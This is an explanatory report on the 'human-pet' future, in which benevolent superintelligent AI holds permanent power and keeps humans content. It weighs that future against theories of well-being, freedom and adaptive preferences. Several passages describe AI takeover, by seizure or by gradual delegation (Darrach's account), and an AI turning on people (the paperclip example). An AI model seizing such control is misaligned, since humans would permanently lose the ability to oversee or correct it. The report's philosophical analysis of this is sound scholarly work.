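# Humans as the contented pets of AI: why the same future is judged both good and catastrophic

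## What is the human-pet future, and who has called it good or bad?

The human-pet future is a lasting future in which superintelligent AI systems hold all effective power and keep humans safe, cared for and content, roughly as a kind owner looks after a dog. Writers on artificial intelligence have long considered the possibility that machines will become far more capable than people and run the world. Many of the futures they describe end in human extinction, but in others, including this one, people survive under the machines' rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. In this report, the keepers are the AI systems that care for the humans and control their circumstances.

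*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life*, quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told a technology conference in 2015 that people "want to be the family pet". But the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), calls the future Minsky imagined dystopian even if the machines are friendly, because their power alone would make people unfree.

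Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares these three views and gives a practical reason to care which is right. People board planes despite the risk of a crash that kills everyone, because the best case is a safe arrival and the odds are good. If the best case were a hijacking in which everyone was released after a few traumatic days, nobody would need to know the odds to see that boarding was a bad idea. Likewise, if life as pets is the best that superintelligence can offer, and that life is bad, we can decide against building superintelligence without estimating any probabilities. If that life is good, we still have to work out the odds. The argument also assumes that not building superintelligence wouldn't be even worse, and that becoming pets really is the best case. Luck acknowledges the first assumption in a footnote and supports the second only with Minsky's supposition.

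### Where the idea comes from

Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor of *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. He supposed that machines were developing much faster than animals and would eventually be to people what people are to horses and dogs. He thought humans would probably be better off domesticated than they had been in the wild, because owners generally treat their animals kindly and the machines would depend on people as people depend on livestock. Yet he ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine. He later worked the idea of machine evolution into his novel *Erewhon*.

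It is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant as a joke, but it contains both verdicts that people have given ever since. The two do not contradict each other, because someone can believe a life would be more comfortable than the present one and still refuse it.

In his remark about pets, Minsky was describing the best outcome still available after something had gone badly wrong, not a future he recommended. Brad Darrach was reporting on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and late in the article he turned to computers that run a country's economy or its nuclear defences. He wrote that if such a computer ever put its own efficiency above its ethical duties, it could destroy the social order or mankind. Minsky then commented that people might never get control back and would survive only if the computers allowed it. The sentence about pets came next, and Darrach immediately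 went on to call the whole development a catastrophe.

The words may not be Minsky's, either. Darrach was a careless reporter who gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and says a robot that pushed blocks around an office was nearly ready to explore the moon for months on its own. Historians of the field record that Minsky later insisted Darrach had misquoted him, especially in the article's forecast of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. American Heritage (2001) gives a different version of the pets line, in which Minsky says, around 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". That version doesn't mention luck. The line is therefore weak evidence of what Minsky thought about the value of such a life.

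Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made the comparison without calling it good or bad. In *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), an interview that *Omni* ran in slightly different form, he was asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. He said he easily could, that he saw no limit to what machines could do, and that at some time in the future "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". The best-known version of the quotation adds that he is rooting for the machines, but in Liversidge's text that sentence comes from an earlier answer, about whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him.

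By March 2001, within days of Shannon's death, *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine* (Fehlinger, 2001) quoted the two sentences as one passage. Joined together, they make Shannon sound as if he welcomed humanity's demotion. *Omni*'s editors may have joined them, but the longer conversation does not support that reading. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a 1989 visit to him, reports that he doubted machines "would take over". Shannon did not say whether the future he described would be good or bad, but later readers have. The headline of TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents his remark as a warning, but the article interprets it as a picture of companionship and mutual loyalty.

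Wozniak is the only one of these speakers who plainly welcomed the prospect. Fortune (2015) reported that he told the Freescale Technology Forum in Austin, Texas, that the idea of AI being in charge of everything had scared him at first but now comforted him. He expected the change to be hundreds of years away and "really good for humans". Silicon UK's *Apple Co-Founder Wozniak Predicts AI Will ‘Treat Humans As Pets’* gives his reason, which is that the machines will be clever enough to know they have to preserve nature, and humans are part of nature. He added that people were the machines' original gods. He had also begun feeding his dog steak and chicken every night, because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated. The Independent's headline, *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*, also presented his view as a warning.

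### The reference case

These people described different futures. Butler's machines need humans, Minsky's only tolerate them, and Wozniak's feel something like a duty to them. People can argue for a long time about whether the future would be good if one side is picturing the steak-fed dog and the other a dog whose owner may tire of it. This report therefore uses one version, called the reference case, which meets five conditions.

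1. The keepers hold all effective power. No human, and no group of humans acting together, could stop them from doing something that they had decided to do.
2. Every human is healthy, safe and sincerely content. The humans know who is in charge, and their satisfaction is not a show that they put on for the keepers.
3. The keepers are benevolent. They want the humans' lives to go well for the humans' own sake, and they do not keep them for labour or amusement.
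4. The humans can neither change the arrangement nor leave it.
5. The arrangement is permanent. The keepers do not relent, wear out or lose interest, and nobody arrives from outside to end it.

In the reference case, humans have no way out and their situation is permanent. Permanence is a separate condition, because prisoners who can't open the door may still have a release date.

Several of these conditions deliberately assume that the keepers behave well. Whether real superintelligent systems would do so is a question of fact, and Butler and Wozniak gave poor reasons for expecting it. Butler relied on the machines' need for people, which would end once machines could build and repair one another. Wozniak relied on intelligence to produce care, but an intellect can exceed human performance in every domain without caring about humans. Sparrow cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has the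 goal of making paperclips and uses people as raw material. The risk that AIs might turn on us is a good reason to fear a real attempt to bring this future about, but it does not count against the reference case, which is a test of values that assumes the arrangement has come about. An objection that still holds when the keepers are kind and reliable is an objection to the arrangement itself.

Some features of this future are left unspecified because changing any of them might change the verdict. The keepers may leave human nature alone, or they may breed, drug or train people to be easily contented. There may be ten billion humans or a few thousand in a reserve. The keepers may be conscious, with lives of their own that go well or badly, or they may have no experiences at all.

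The arrangement could also come about in different ways. The keepers might seize power, people might vote to hand it over, or it might pass to the keepers without anyone deciding that it should. Darrach sketches the last case. Economic planners delegate control to computers because the economy has become too complicated for them, the armed forces do the same for speed, and diplomats come to rely on machines that simulate the other side. Each step is sensible at the time. By the end, Minsky remarks in the article, switching off the system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off its food supply.

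### Contented people and unhappy ones

The physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In some of them, superintelligence never arrives, because people destroy themselves first or suppress the technology. In "enslaved god", it arrives and humans keep it confined. In two others, AI replaces humanity. The reference case belongs with the scenarios in which humans survive but an AI holds more power than they do, and three of those are close to it.

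In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, everybody knows the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. The "protector god" makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling of being in control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

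Humans in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario have as little power as those in the reference case, but they are not content. In the protector god scenario, humans are happy partly because they are mistaken about their position, whereas nobody in the reference case is mistaken about theirs. The benevolent dictator scenario is therefore the closest match, although most people, rather than everyone, approve of the dictator. In the reference case everyone is content, and the conditions rule out any exit.

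Hardly anyone will defend the zoo. Its inmates are miserable and want something else, and they would say so if asked. Someone who cares only about happiness can condemn it, and so can someone who cares only about whether people get what they want. Condemning the zoo therefore doesn't require settling which of them is right about value.

In the reference case everyone is content and nobody complains, so none of that evidence exists. Even Sparrow's worry that such pets would live in fear of their owners no longer applies, because frightened people are not content. Critics must then find something wrong with the arrangement that doesn't affect how anyone in it feels, and explain why their judgement from outside should outweigh that of the people who live there. Defenders must explain why contentment should settle the matter, when keepers this powerful could presumably produce it in almost any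 conditions. The happy version is more useful to argue about than the zoo because neither side has to address these questions in the zoo case.

### Three meanings of "good for humanity"

Wozniak said that the future would be good for humans. Sparrow says that superintelligence would be disastrous for humanity. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because "good for humanity" can mean at least three things, and a person may accept it in one sense and reject it in another.

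Calling this future good may mean that it is good for each person. The question is then about well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person living it, rather than how good that life is for others or for the world. To answer the question, one would ask whether each individual's life goes well. Wozniak's remarks fit this sense best, because safety, care and good meals benefit the particular people who receive them.

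"Good" may also mean good for humankind as a continuing group, which can fare differently from its members. A language can die out while all its last speakers prosper in another one. There are far more dogs than wolves, so living with people has served dogs well in numbers, but that doesn't help a dog with a cruel owner. People disagree about what counts as faring well for humankind. If survival is enough, the reference case does well, since it keeps the species going for as long as the keepers last. If humankind must also run its own affairs or go on to do new things, the reference case does badly, however cheerful people are. The luck in Minsky's remark is mostly the luck of surviving, since the alternative he had in mind was that the computers would not keep people at all.

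Finally, it may mean good all things considered, including whatever matters besides human interests: the animals, the keepers themselves if they are conscious, the fairness of how the keepers came to power, and perhaps values that belong to no individual. The question is then hardly limited to humanity. One of the people Darrach interviewed, the computer-memory specialist Ross Quillian, hoped that people and machines could work together, but said that if he had to choose, his loyalty was to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. Someone with Quillian's loyalties could agree with everything Sparrow writes about human freedom and still call the outcome good, provided that the machines' lives were rich enough. That defence is not open to people who count only human interests.

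The same future can be good in one of the three senses and bad in another, depending on the size of the human population. Suppose that in the reference case the keepers maintain only five thousand people, all of them delighted with life. Each person's life goes as well as before, but humankind has shrunk to the size of a village, and its survival depends on very few people. Whether this future is good all things considered depends on whether it matters that billions of other good lives never happen, and philosophers disagree about that. So when somebody says that the human-pet future would be good or bad for humanity, it is fair to ask which sense they mean before asking whether the claim is true.

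### Good in itself and good for something

The debate also relies heavily on the distinction between intrinsic value, which a thing has if it is good in itself, and instrumental value, which it has if it is good because of what it leads to. Enjoying a piece of music is a standard example of intrinsic value, and most people would find it odd to be asked what the enjoyment is for. A visit to the dentist has instrumental value, because people want it only for the sake of healthy teeth.

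Many things, most notably freedom, are good both in themselves and as a means to other goods, and the reference case tends to separate the two. Luck observes that most people consider freedom an important good, and that the political philosopher Philip Pettit considers it necessary for others, including justice and democracy. Freedom is also useful in ordinary life. People who can make their own decisions can usually feed, house and protect themselves better than a distant authority would, because they know more about their own needs and care more about them.

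Humans would not need freedom to secure food and safety, because their keepers know more than they do, care about them, and provide both without help. A critic must therefore argue either that freedom is good in itself or that it is part of some further good that nobody can give to someone else. Pettit's examples suit the second argument fairly well, because keepers can provide food, but it is much less clear that they can provide democracy to people who have no power over them.

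The value of survival changes in a similar way. Survival usually has great instrumental value because people who live through a defeat may recover what they lost. This is why "at least we would still be here" sounds like a strong point in favour of any outcome short of extinction. In the reference case, the arrangement is permanent and the humans cannot alter it, so they cannot recover what they lost. If survival there is worth having, its worth must come from the lives the contented humans lead.

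## Would contented human pets be living well?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Derek Parfit sorted their answers into three families in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against his scheme but describes it as standard.

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only of pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life go better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Some philosophers count perfectionism as a version of objective-list theory, but perfectionists also explain why certain things are good for people. They think a good life develops distinctively human capacities, such as reasoning.

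### Hedonism

In *Theories of Well-being*, Crisp (2016) separates hedonism about well-being from the psychological claim that people always pursue whatever they think will bring them the most pleasure. Someone can reject the psychological claim and still think that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it. Jeremy Bentham is the best-known modern hedonist about well-being.

Hedonists would say that the humans in the reference case are living well. The humans are sincerely content, so their experience is pleasant on the whole, and health and safety spare them many of the usual sources of pain. Their lack of power and the locked door would count against their lives only if they minded, and they don't. *Animal Morality* makes the same point about animals, noting that if well-being is only a matter of feeling, taking away an individual's freedom cannot make it worse off unless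 it feels worse off, then or later.

It is less clear how well the pets would be living. Contentment can be calm or even dull, and a free person with intense joys and some misery might have more pleasure on balance than a placid pet. Still, a world without hunger, untreated illness or fear would probably be better than the present one for most people. A strict hedonist might even object that keepers with such powers should give people more pleasure than contentment provides.

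### Mill's pig

Nineteenth-century critics called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs. John Stuart Mill, a hedonist himself, replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He proposed comparing the quality of two pleasures by consulting people who know both. If nearly all of them prefer one, even though it brings more discontent, and would not trade it for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. Mill thought that such people do prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, since hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in exchange for all of an animal's pleasures. He concluded that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied", and that a pig who disagreed would do so because it knew only its own kind of life.

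Mill also distinguished happiness from contentment, and this distinction matters more for the reference case than his example of the pig. A being that can enjoy very little is easy to satisfy completely, while one with greater capacities will nearly always feel that something is missing. Mill would therefore not have concluded that people were happy just because they were all content. They might be content because their lives are rich, or because they can't imagine anything better.

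The kept humans may not resemble Mill's satisfied pig, though. If they can still read, argue, play the cello and fall in love, they have access to the pleasures Mill ranked highest. The comparison fits only if the keepers have bred or trained these capacities out of them, which the reference case leaves open. Mill's test is also hard to apply, because a judge would have to know life both with and without the keepers, and only the generation that lived through the change would know both.

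Hedonists who side with Bentham have a good reply to Mill. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, then the pig's life is worse only because it has less pleasure, and a pet with as much pleasure as a free person would live just as well. If they are better for some other reason, such as the sense of dignity that Mill himself mentions, then something besides pleasure makes lives better, and Mill has given up hedonism. It is hard to see a third option, so his verdict on the pig is most useful to people who aren't hedonists.

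Hedonists can also question whether Mill's judges are qualified, since no human has ever been a pig. A philosopher who has enjoyed a good dinner knows only what that pleasure is like for a philosopher. When she imagines a life of nothing else, she imagines a boredom that the pig doesn't feel.

### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp devised a harder case in his book *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). A soul waiting to be born can live as either Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn would write wonderful music, enjoy success, company and travel, and die at seventy-seven. The oyster would feel only a mild, steady pleasure, something like lying drunk in a warm bath. When the soul picks Haydn, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

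Suppose that pleasure adds up over time. If Haydn's 77 years contain an average of h units of pleasure per year and the oyster's life contains e, the oyster ends up with more pleasure once it has lived longer than 77 × h/e years, as long as e is above zero. If Haydn's pleasures are ten thousand times as intense, the oyster overtakes him after 770,000 years. A hedonist who adds up pleasure this way has to recommend the oyster's life if the angel offers a million years of it. Many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's lasted.

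Some hedonists accept the result. They say that nobody can intuitively grasp a million years, and that people who imagine the oyster's life add a boredom the oyster never feels. Others claim that no amount of faint pleasure could equal the best human pleasures. But we can imagine a series of lives between Haydn's and the oyster's, each slightly less intense than the one before and enormously longer. If every step is an improvement, the oyster's life is the best. To avoid that conclusion, a hedonist must say that at some point in the series a barely noticeable loss of intensity outweighs any gain in length, and it is hard to say where or why.

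The case of Haydn and the oyster counts against keeping people content by giving them very long, dim lives, but not against a kept life with Haydn's pleasures. Haydn was himself kept to some extent. He served the Esterházy princes for almost thirty years, and his first contract required him to wear livery and forbade him to compose for anyone else without permission. Unlike the humans in the reference case, he could resign, but people who prefer his life to the oyster's rarely seem to mind the restrictions he lived under.

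### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick's objection to hedonism, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), persuaded far more philosophers. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a person's brain so that she believed she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached. She could plan her experiences two years at a time, and once inside she would not know they were artificial. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life.

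Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he gave three reasons why they might. People want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also don't want to live in a world no deeper than what people can construct. If they would give up pleasure for such reasons, something matters to them besides how their lives feel.

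It doesn't strictly follow that reality is good for people, since they might value the wrong things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which most people care about reality for its own sake because it really is valuable. If this inference works, it refutes every theory on which only mental states make a life go well. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists twenty-eight authors who had taken the argument as a decisive objection to such theories.

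In both Nozick's experience machine and the human-pet future, someone else arranges people's lasting contentment. In his second version, in *The Examined Life* (1989), friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy even provide the machines. But the person in the tank only seems to have friends or write a novel, and is wrong about nearly everything, whereas a kept human has real companions, really plays the cello and knows who is in charge. Only Nozick's complaint about living in a constructed world also applies to the kept human, because the keepers control the world their humans live in.

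His argument applies better to Tegmark's protector god, who keeps people happy partly by hiding from them. Those people are like a businessman the philosopher Shelly Kagan described in 1994. The businessman is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain.

Even if Nozick was right, his argument would show only that contentment isn't enough to make the lives in the reference case good. It wouldn't show that those lives are bad, because they have the contact with reality that life in the tank lacks.

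### Experiments on the machine

For decades, philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse Nozick's experience machine. In 2012, Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality. But roughly a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the scenario, for example that the machine might break down. Some also mentioned their responsibilities to others, which Nozick had asked readers to leave aside.

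Training in philosophy may not do much to prevent such failures of imagination. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found in 2018 that they affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople who did.

People might also refuse because the machine would take them away from the life they know. Psychologists call an unjustified preference for the way things already are "status quo bias". *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about one in ten swapped when given the chance.

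To test for this bias, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each of three versions of a story, to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in a machine and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent wanted to return to reality when the story contained nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

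If reality in itself mattered greatly to people, most should have wanted to wake up, especially if they would wake up in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they have been living, whether it is real or virtual. But his groups were small. The 54 per cent was thirteen students out of 24, which is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to three quarters. De Brigard also didn't ask any of his groups Nozick's original question, so nobody can say exactly how much the reversal changed their answers.

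His scenarios have their own status quo bias, because staying in the machine is now the familiar option, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that someone who unplugs may lose everyone she has ever known, so she might stay for their sake and not because she fears change.

Weijers tried to design a choice in which neither option was more familiar. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris must now settle in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Asked what would be best for him, 54.5 per cent of the students picked the machine. (Rowland counts 82 students, but a note in Weijers's paper gives 77, and only 77 fits the percentage.) Nozick's machine had been accepted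 by 16 per cent, so the new story raised support by almost 40 points.

Status quo bias accounts for only part of that rise. Weijers (2018), in the talk slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes about 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to making the status quo neutral. The wording may also matter. In the 2011 version of the story, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students, just over 60 per cent, chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and support was about six points lower. This difference may be chance, since the two groups were different students in different years, but it is what one would expect if people care whether their choices are real.

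The slides also report a more direct test of how much relationships matter. Weijers recruited 140 Americans online, and 42 per cent of them thought they should accept a permanent place in an experience machine. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, and 68 per cent of them thought they should accept. Weijers says that a wish to keep existing relationships might explain most or all of what looked like status quo bias. That wish isn't irrational, and the keepers could grant it.

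Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's machine thought experiment with one about a pill. They found that 29 per cent of subjects would accept the machine, but 53 per cent the pill. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the pill changes how people feel without changing their perception of the world, so it does not test whether they value reality. For the same reason, the pill is a better model of kept life than the machine, at least if the keepers use drugs to make people content.

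In most of these choices, the machine offered more pleasure than real life. A person might value both reality and pleasure and still choose the machine when it offers far more pleasure. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, and it would explain why De Brigard's students treated Monaco and the prison so differently. To test it, Rowland rewrote the story about Boris so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose the real life.

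People taking the survey could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Weijers and Nicholls (2018, *Freebie Problem*) also raise the freebie problem, which is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who is almost certain of hedonism should choose it in case it turns out to matter. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 described the choice as making no difference, and that most said reality matters in itself. That is decent evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

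Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces pure pleasure and nothing else. Only 5.3 per cent said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. But the machine takes away all activity and company, whereas the AI keepers do not, and a person could reject that future without thinking it bad for the individuals in it.

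The experiments considerably weaken Nozick's argument, because people who refuse his machine may be protecting familiar lives or loved ones rather than reality as such. But the experiments don't establish hedonism. If people cared only about pleasure, nearly everyone should have sent Boris to the machine, and about 45 per cent didn't. Weijers claims only that his fairest scenario provides no strong evidence either way. A survey of what people prefer can't settle what is good for them, whichever option the majority chooses.

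De Brigard's reversal can also test reactions to the human-pet future. People who reject that future are comparing it with the only life they know. Suppose they learned that kind keepers had been running the world since long before they were born, and were offered the chance to send the keepers away for good, along with the safety and medicine they provide. Anyone who would decline, but would also refuse to let keepers take over today, may care more about familiarity than about self-government.

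### Desire theory and the desires of people today

On the standard version of desire theory, a person's desire is fulfilled if what she wanted happens, whether or not she ever finds out. Contentment is therefore not enough for living well, because a person can be content while wrongly believing she has what she wants. Kagan's businessman wants real love and doesn't get it, so his life is going worse than he thinks.

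The kept humans know that AI is in charge. If they badly wanted to run the world themselves, it would be strange for them to be sincerely content, so they presumably lack this desire or feel it only weakly. The keepers want the humans' lives to go well and can give them most of what they do want. Desire theorists can therefore agree with hedonists that these people live well, unless their desires don't count because of how the keepers shaped them (the problem of adaptive preferences). A stricter version of the theory counts only the desires that people would have if they were fully informed. Its verdict is uncertain, because nobody knows whether kept humans who had tried self-government would want it.

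Many people alive today want their descendants to govern themselves, and in the reference case their descendants never do. On an unrestricted desire theory, every frustrated desire makes life go worse for the person who has it. The kept humans don't have this desire, so if its frustration harms anyone, it harms the people who have it now. Not everyone today has it. When Wozniak said that people want to be the family pet, he was speaking at least for himself, and the outcome would be a success for someone who really wants that.

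Many of today's people may be dead by the time the keepers take over. Epicurus thought that nothing can harm the dead, because there is nobody left to be harmed. George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim is the person who was once alive. If the world ended during the next presidency, the current president would already be the last but one, although nobody knows it yet. Similarly, if humans permanently lose control in the next century, people working to prevent it are already working for a lost cause. The later event makes it true that what they wanted was not going to happen, without causing anything in the past.

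Parfit raises a different difficulty with the example of a traveller who meets a seriously ill stranger, hopes he will recover, and never hears of him again. Years later the stranger recovers, but it is hard to believe that this makes the traveller's own life any better. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life, and the wish for self-governing descendants may seem as remote from one's own life as the wish for the stranger's recovery.

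Whether permanent control by AI keepers harms a person who wanted humans to stay in charge depends on what that person has done about it. Parfit describes an exiled parent who tried to give his children a good start but will never learn how their lives turned out. If their lives go badly because of his mistakes, he has failed in something that was part of his own life. By the same reasoning, permanent control by the keepers could harm a campaigner who spent forty years trying to keep humans in charge, or an engineer who built the AI systems on the understanding that people would always be able to switch them off. It is much less plausible that such control harms someone who only said in a survey that humans should stay in charge.

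People who live through the change are a harder case. A woman might want self-government for her first forty years and then, under the keepers, be content without it for another forty. Parfit defines desire theory by what would best fulfil someone's desires throughout his life, which suggests that her earlier wish still counts. But people outgrow many of their desires, and few adults are worse off for never becoming the train driver they wanted to be at six. Whether she outgrew her wish for self-government or resigned herself to losing it depends on how she came to be content.

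Frustrating today's desires can therefore harm people, but only some people and only on some versions of the theory. That gives those people a reason to object to the human-pet future, but it is no reason to think that the pets are living badly.

### Goods on a list

There is no agreed list to use when applying an objective-list theory. Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived and being deprived of liberty or dignity.

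Kept humans can have many of the things that make a life good. They can have close friends, raise children if their keepers allow it, study mathematics and listen to Haydn, and they may have more time for these things than most people do now. Their keepers do not deceive them about their position. But they have lost a good deal of liberty, because they can't leave, and perhaps some dignity. It is also doubtful how much they can achieve when their keepers could do everything better.

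So the verdict is mixed, and because the theory provides no way to add up the items, two people can accept the same list and still disagree completely about the reference case. Someone who sees liberty as one good among ten could conclude that these lives go very well. But they go badly if liberty outweighs the other goods, or if those goods lose their value without it.

The main objection to any such list is that it can count something as good for people who have no interest in it. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person must be able to engage her in some way, at least if she were rational and aware. If a contented cellist in the reference case is told that she lacks political liberty, she may reply that she understands what it is and doesn't want it. Defenders of the list can answer that people sometimes fail to see what they lack. We would feel sorry for a man who had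 never had a close friend, for example, even if he didn't miss friendship.

### Capacities and what kind of creature one is

Perfectionists can better explain why life as a pet might suit a dog but not a human. A well-fed dog that walks with its owner and follows scents in the park is using most of its capacities. Perfectionists, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, think a human life goes well when the person develops the capacities central to being human. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka divides human rationality into a theoretical part, used in forming beliefs, and a practical part, used in forming and carrying out plans.

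The reference case leaves plenty of room for theoretical reason. Benevolent keepers who were perfectionists would presumably be excellent teachers, and their humans might understand far more physics than anyone does today. People could also use practical reason to plan a garden, train for a race or decide whom to marry, as long as the keepers let them. But they could not decide together how their society will be run in any way that binds the keepers, and private choices like these do not exercise the capacity for collective self-government.

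How much the loss of collective self-government matters depends on whether it is central to human nature or just one use of a more general ability to plan. Aristotle, who called humans political animals, would probably have thought it central. Yet most people in history have lived under rulers they did not choose and could not remove, and it would be harsh to conclude that none of them lived well. A perfectionist can avoid that conclusion by treating development as a matter of degree, so that a king's subjects lacked something but did not lead bad lives. The same would then be true of the kept humans, provided their keepers encouraged their other capacities.

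The table sets out what each theory implies for the reference case.

| Theory | Verdict | Feature that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The kept humans live well | They are content, and their lack of power doesn't make them feel worse |
| Desire theory, applied to the kept humans' desires | They live well, if the desires that the keepers may have shaped still count | They get most of what they want and know who is in charge |
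| Desire theory, applied to the desires of people today | Possibly bad for some people today; no effect on how well the kept humans live | Humans never govern themselves again |
| Objective-list theory | Mixed, depending on the list and the weights | Friendship, knowledge and beauty remain, but liberty is missing |
| Perfectionism | Good in part, and worse the more central self-government is to human nature | People can develop most capacities but cannot jointly direct their society |

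## Does contentment count if the keepers bred or trained it?

To conclude that the kept humans live well, desire theorists have to accept that satisfying adaptive preferences makes a life better. These are preferences that have adjusted, or that someone has adjusted, to the limited options a person has.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster takes his main example from a fable in which a starving fox sees ripe grapes out of reach and decides that they are sour. Elster was criticising utilitarians who judge a policy by whether people get what they want. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

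If preferences adapt easily enough, they also can't guide a benevolent ruler's choices. Elster points out that people whose preferences adapted without limit would be satisfied whatever anyone did. The keepers would be close to this situation, because they could presumably make humans as content in cramped confinement as in luxury. If they cared only about satisfying desires, they would have no reason to provide the better conditions.

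Some ways of adjusting to one's circumstances seem sensible, such as what Elster calls character planning, in which people deliberately work on their own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists do. He contrasts this with the fox in the sour-grapes fable, who changes his mind without noticing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the fox's change of mind as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. One epigraph to Elster's chapter is the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer, which asks for the serenity to accept what one can't change. The kept humans can't change their situation, so accepting it may be wise, but that doesn't make the situation good.

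The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, not only at how satisfied they are, because people adjust to poverty and mistreatment. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discussed a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only one widow in forty did, although widows were generally worse off. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described an Indian woman named Vasanti, whose husband beat her. For years Vasanti thought of the beatings as painful but part of a woman's lot.

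In these cases, any outsider can see what is missing. The kept humans are healthy and safe, so the main thing they could have got used to living without is liberty, and people disagree about whether a contented person is worse off without it. Calling their contentment adaptive doesn't settle this. Nussbaum has an answer, because her list of central human capabilities includes taking an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life. But she also accepts that some adjustment is healthy, and that adults are probably better off having given up a childhood wish to fly like a bird. For her, what people have stopped wanting matters more than how they stopped. Critics who borrow her argument therefore still have to defend the value of self-government.

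### Sumner's two conditions

The philosopher L. W. Sumner wanted to discount some contentment without telling people what they ought to value. He argued in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992) that a person's life goes well when she can endorse it by her own priorities. But like Nozick, he thought people usually want more than the appearance of achievement or friendship.

In a later book, *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), Sumner concluded that a person's happiness counts as well-being only if it is informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, examines the two conditions. Happiness is informed if it doesn't rest on false beliefs about the parts of life that matter to the person, and if learning more would not change how she judges her life. It is autonomous if her standards are her own and do not come from something like coercion,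 indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner borrowed Sen's examples of the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife. He objected that such people had never had a chance to form their own values, not that they valued the wrong things.

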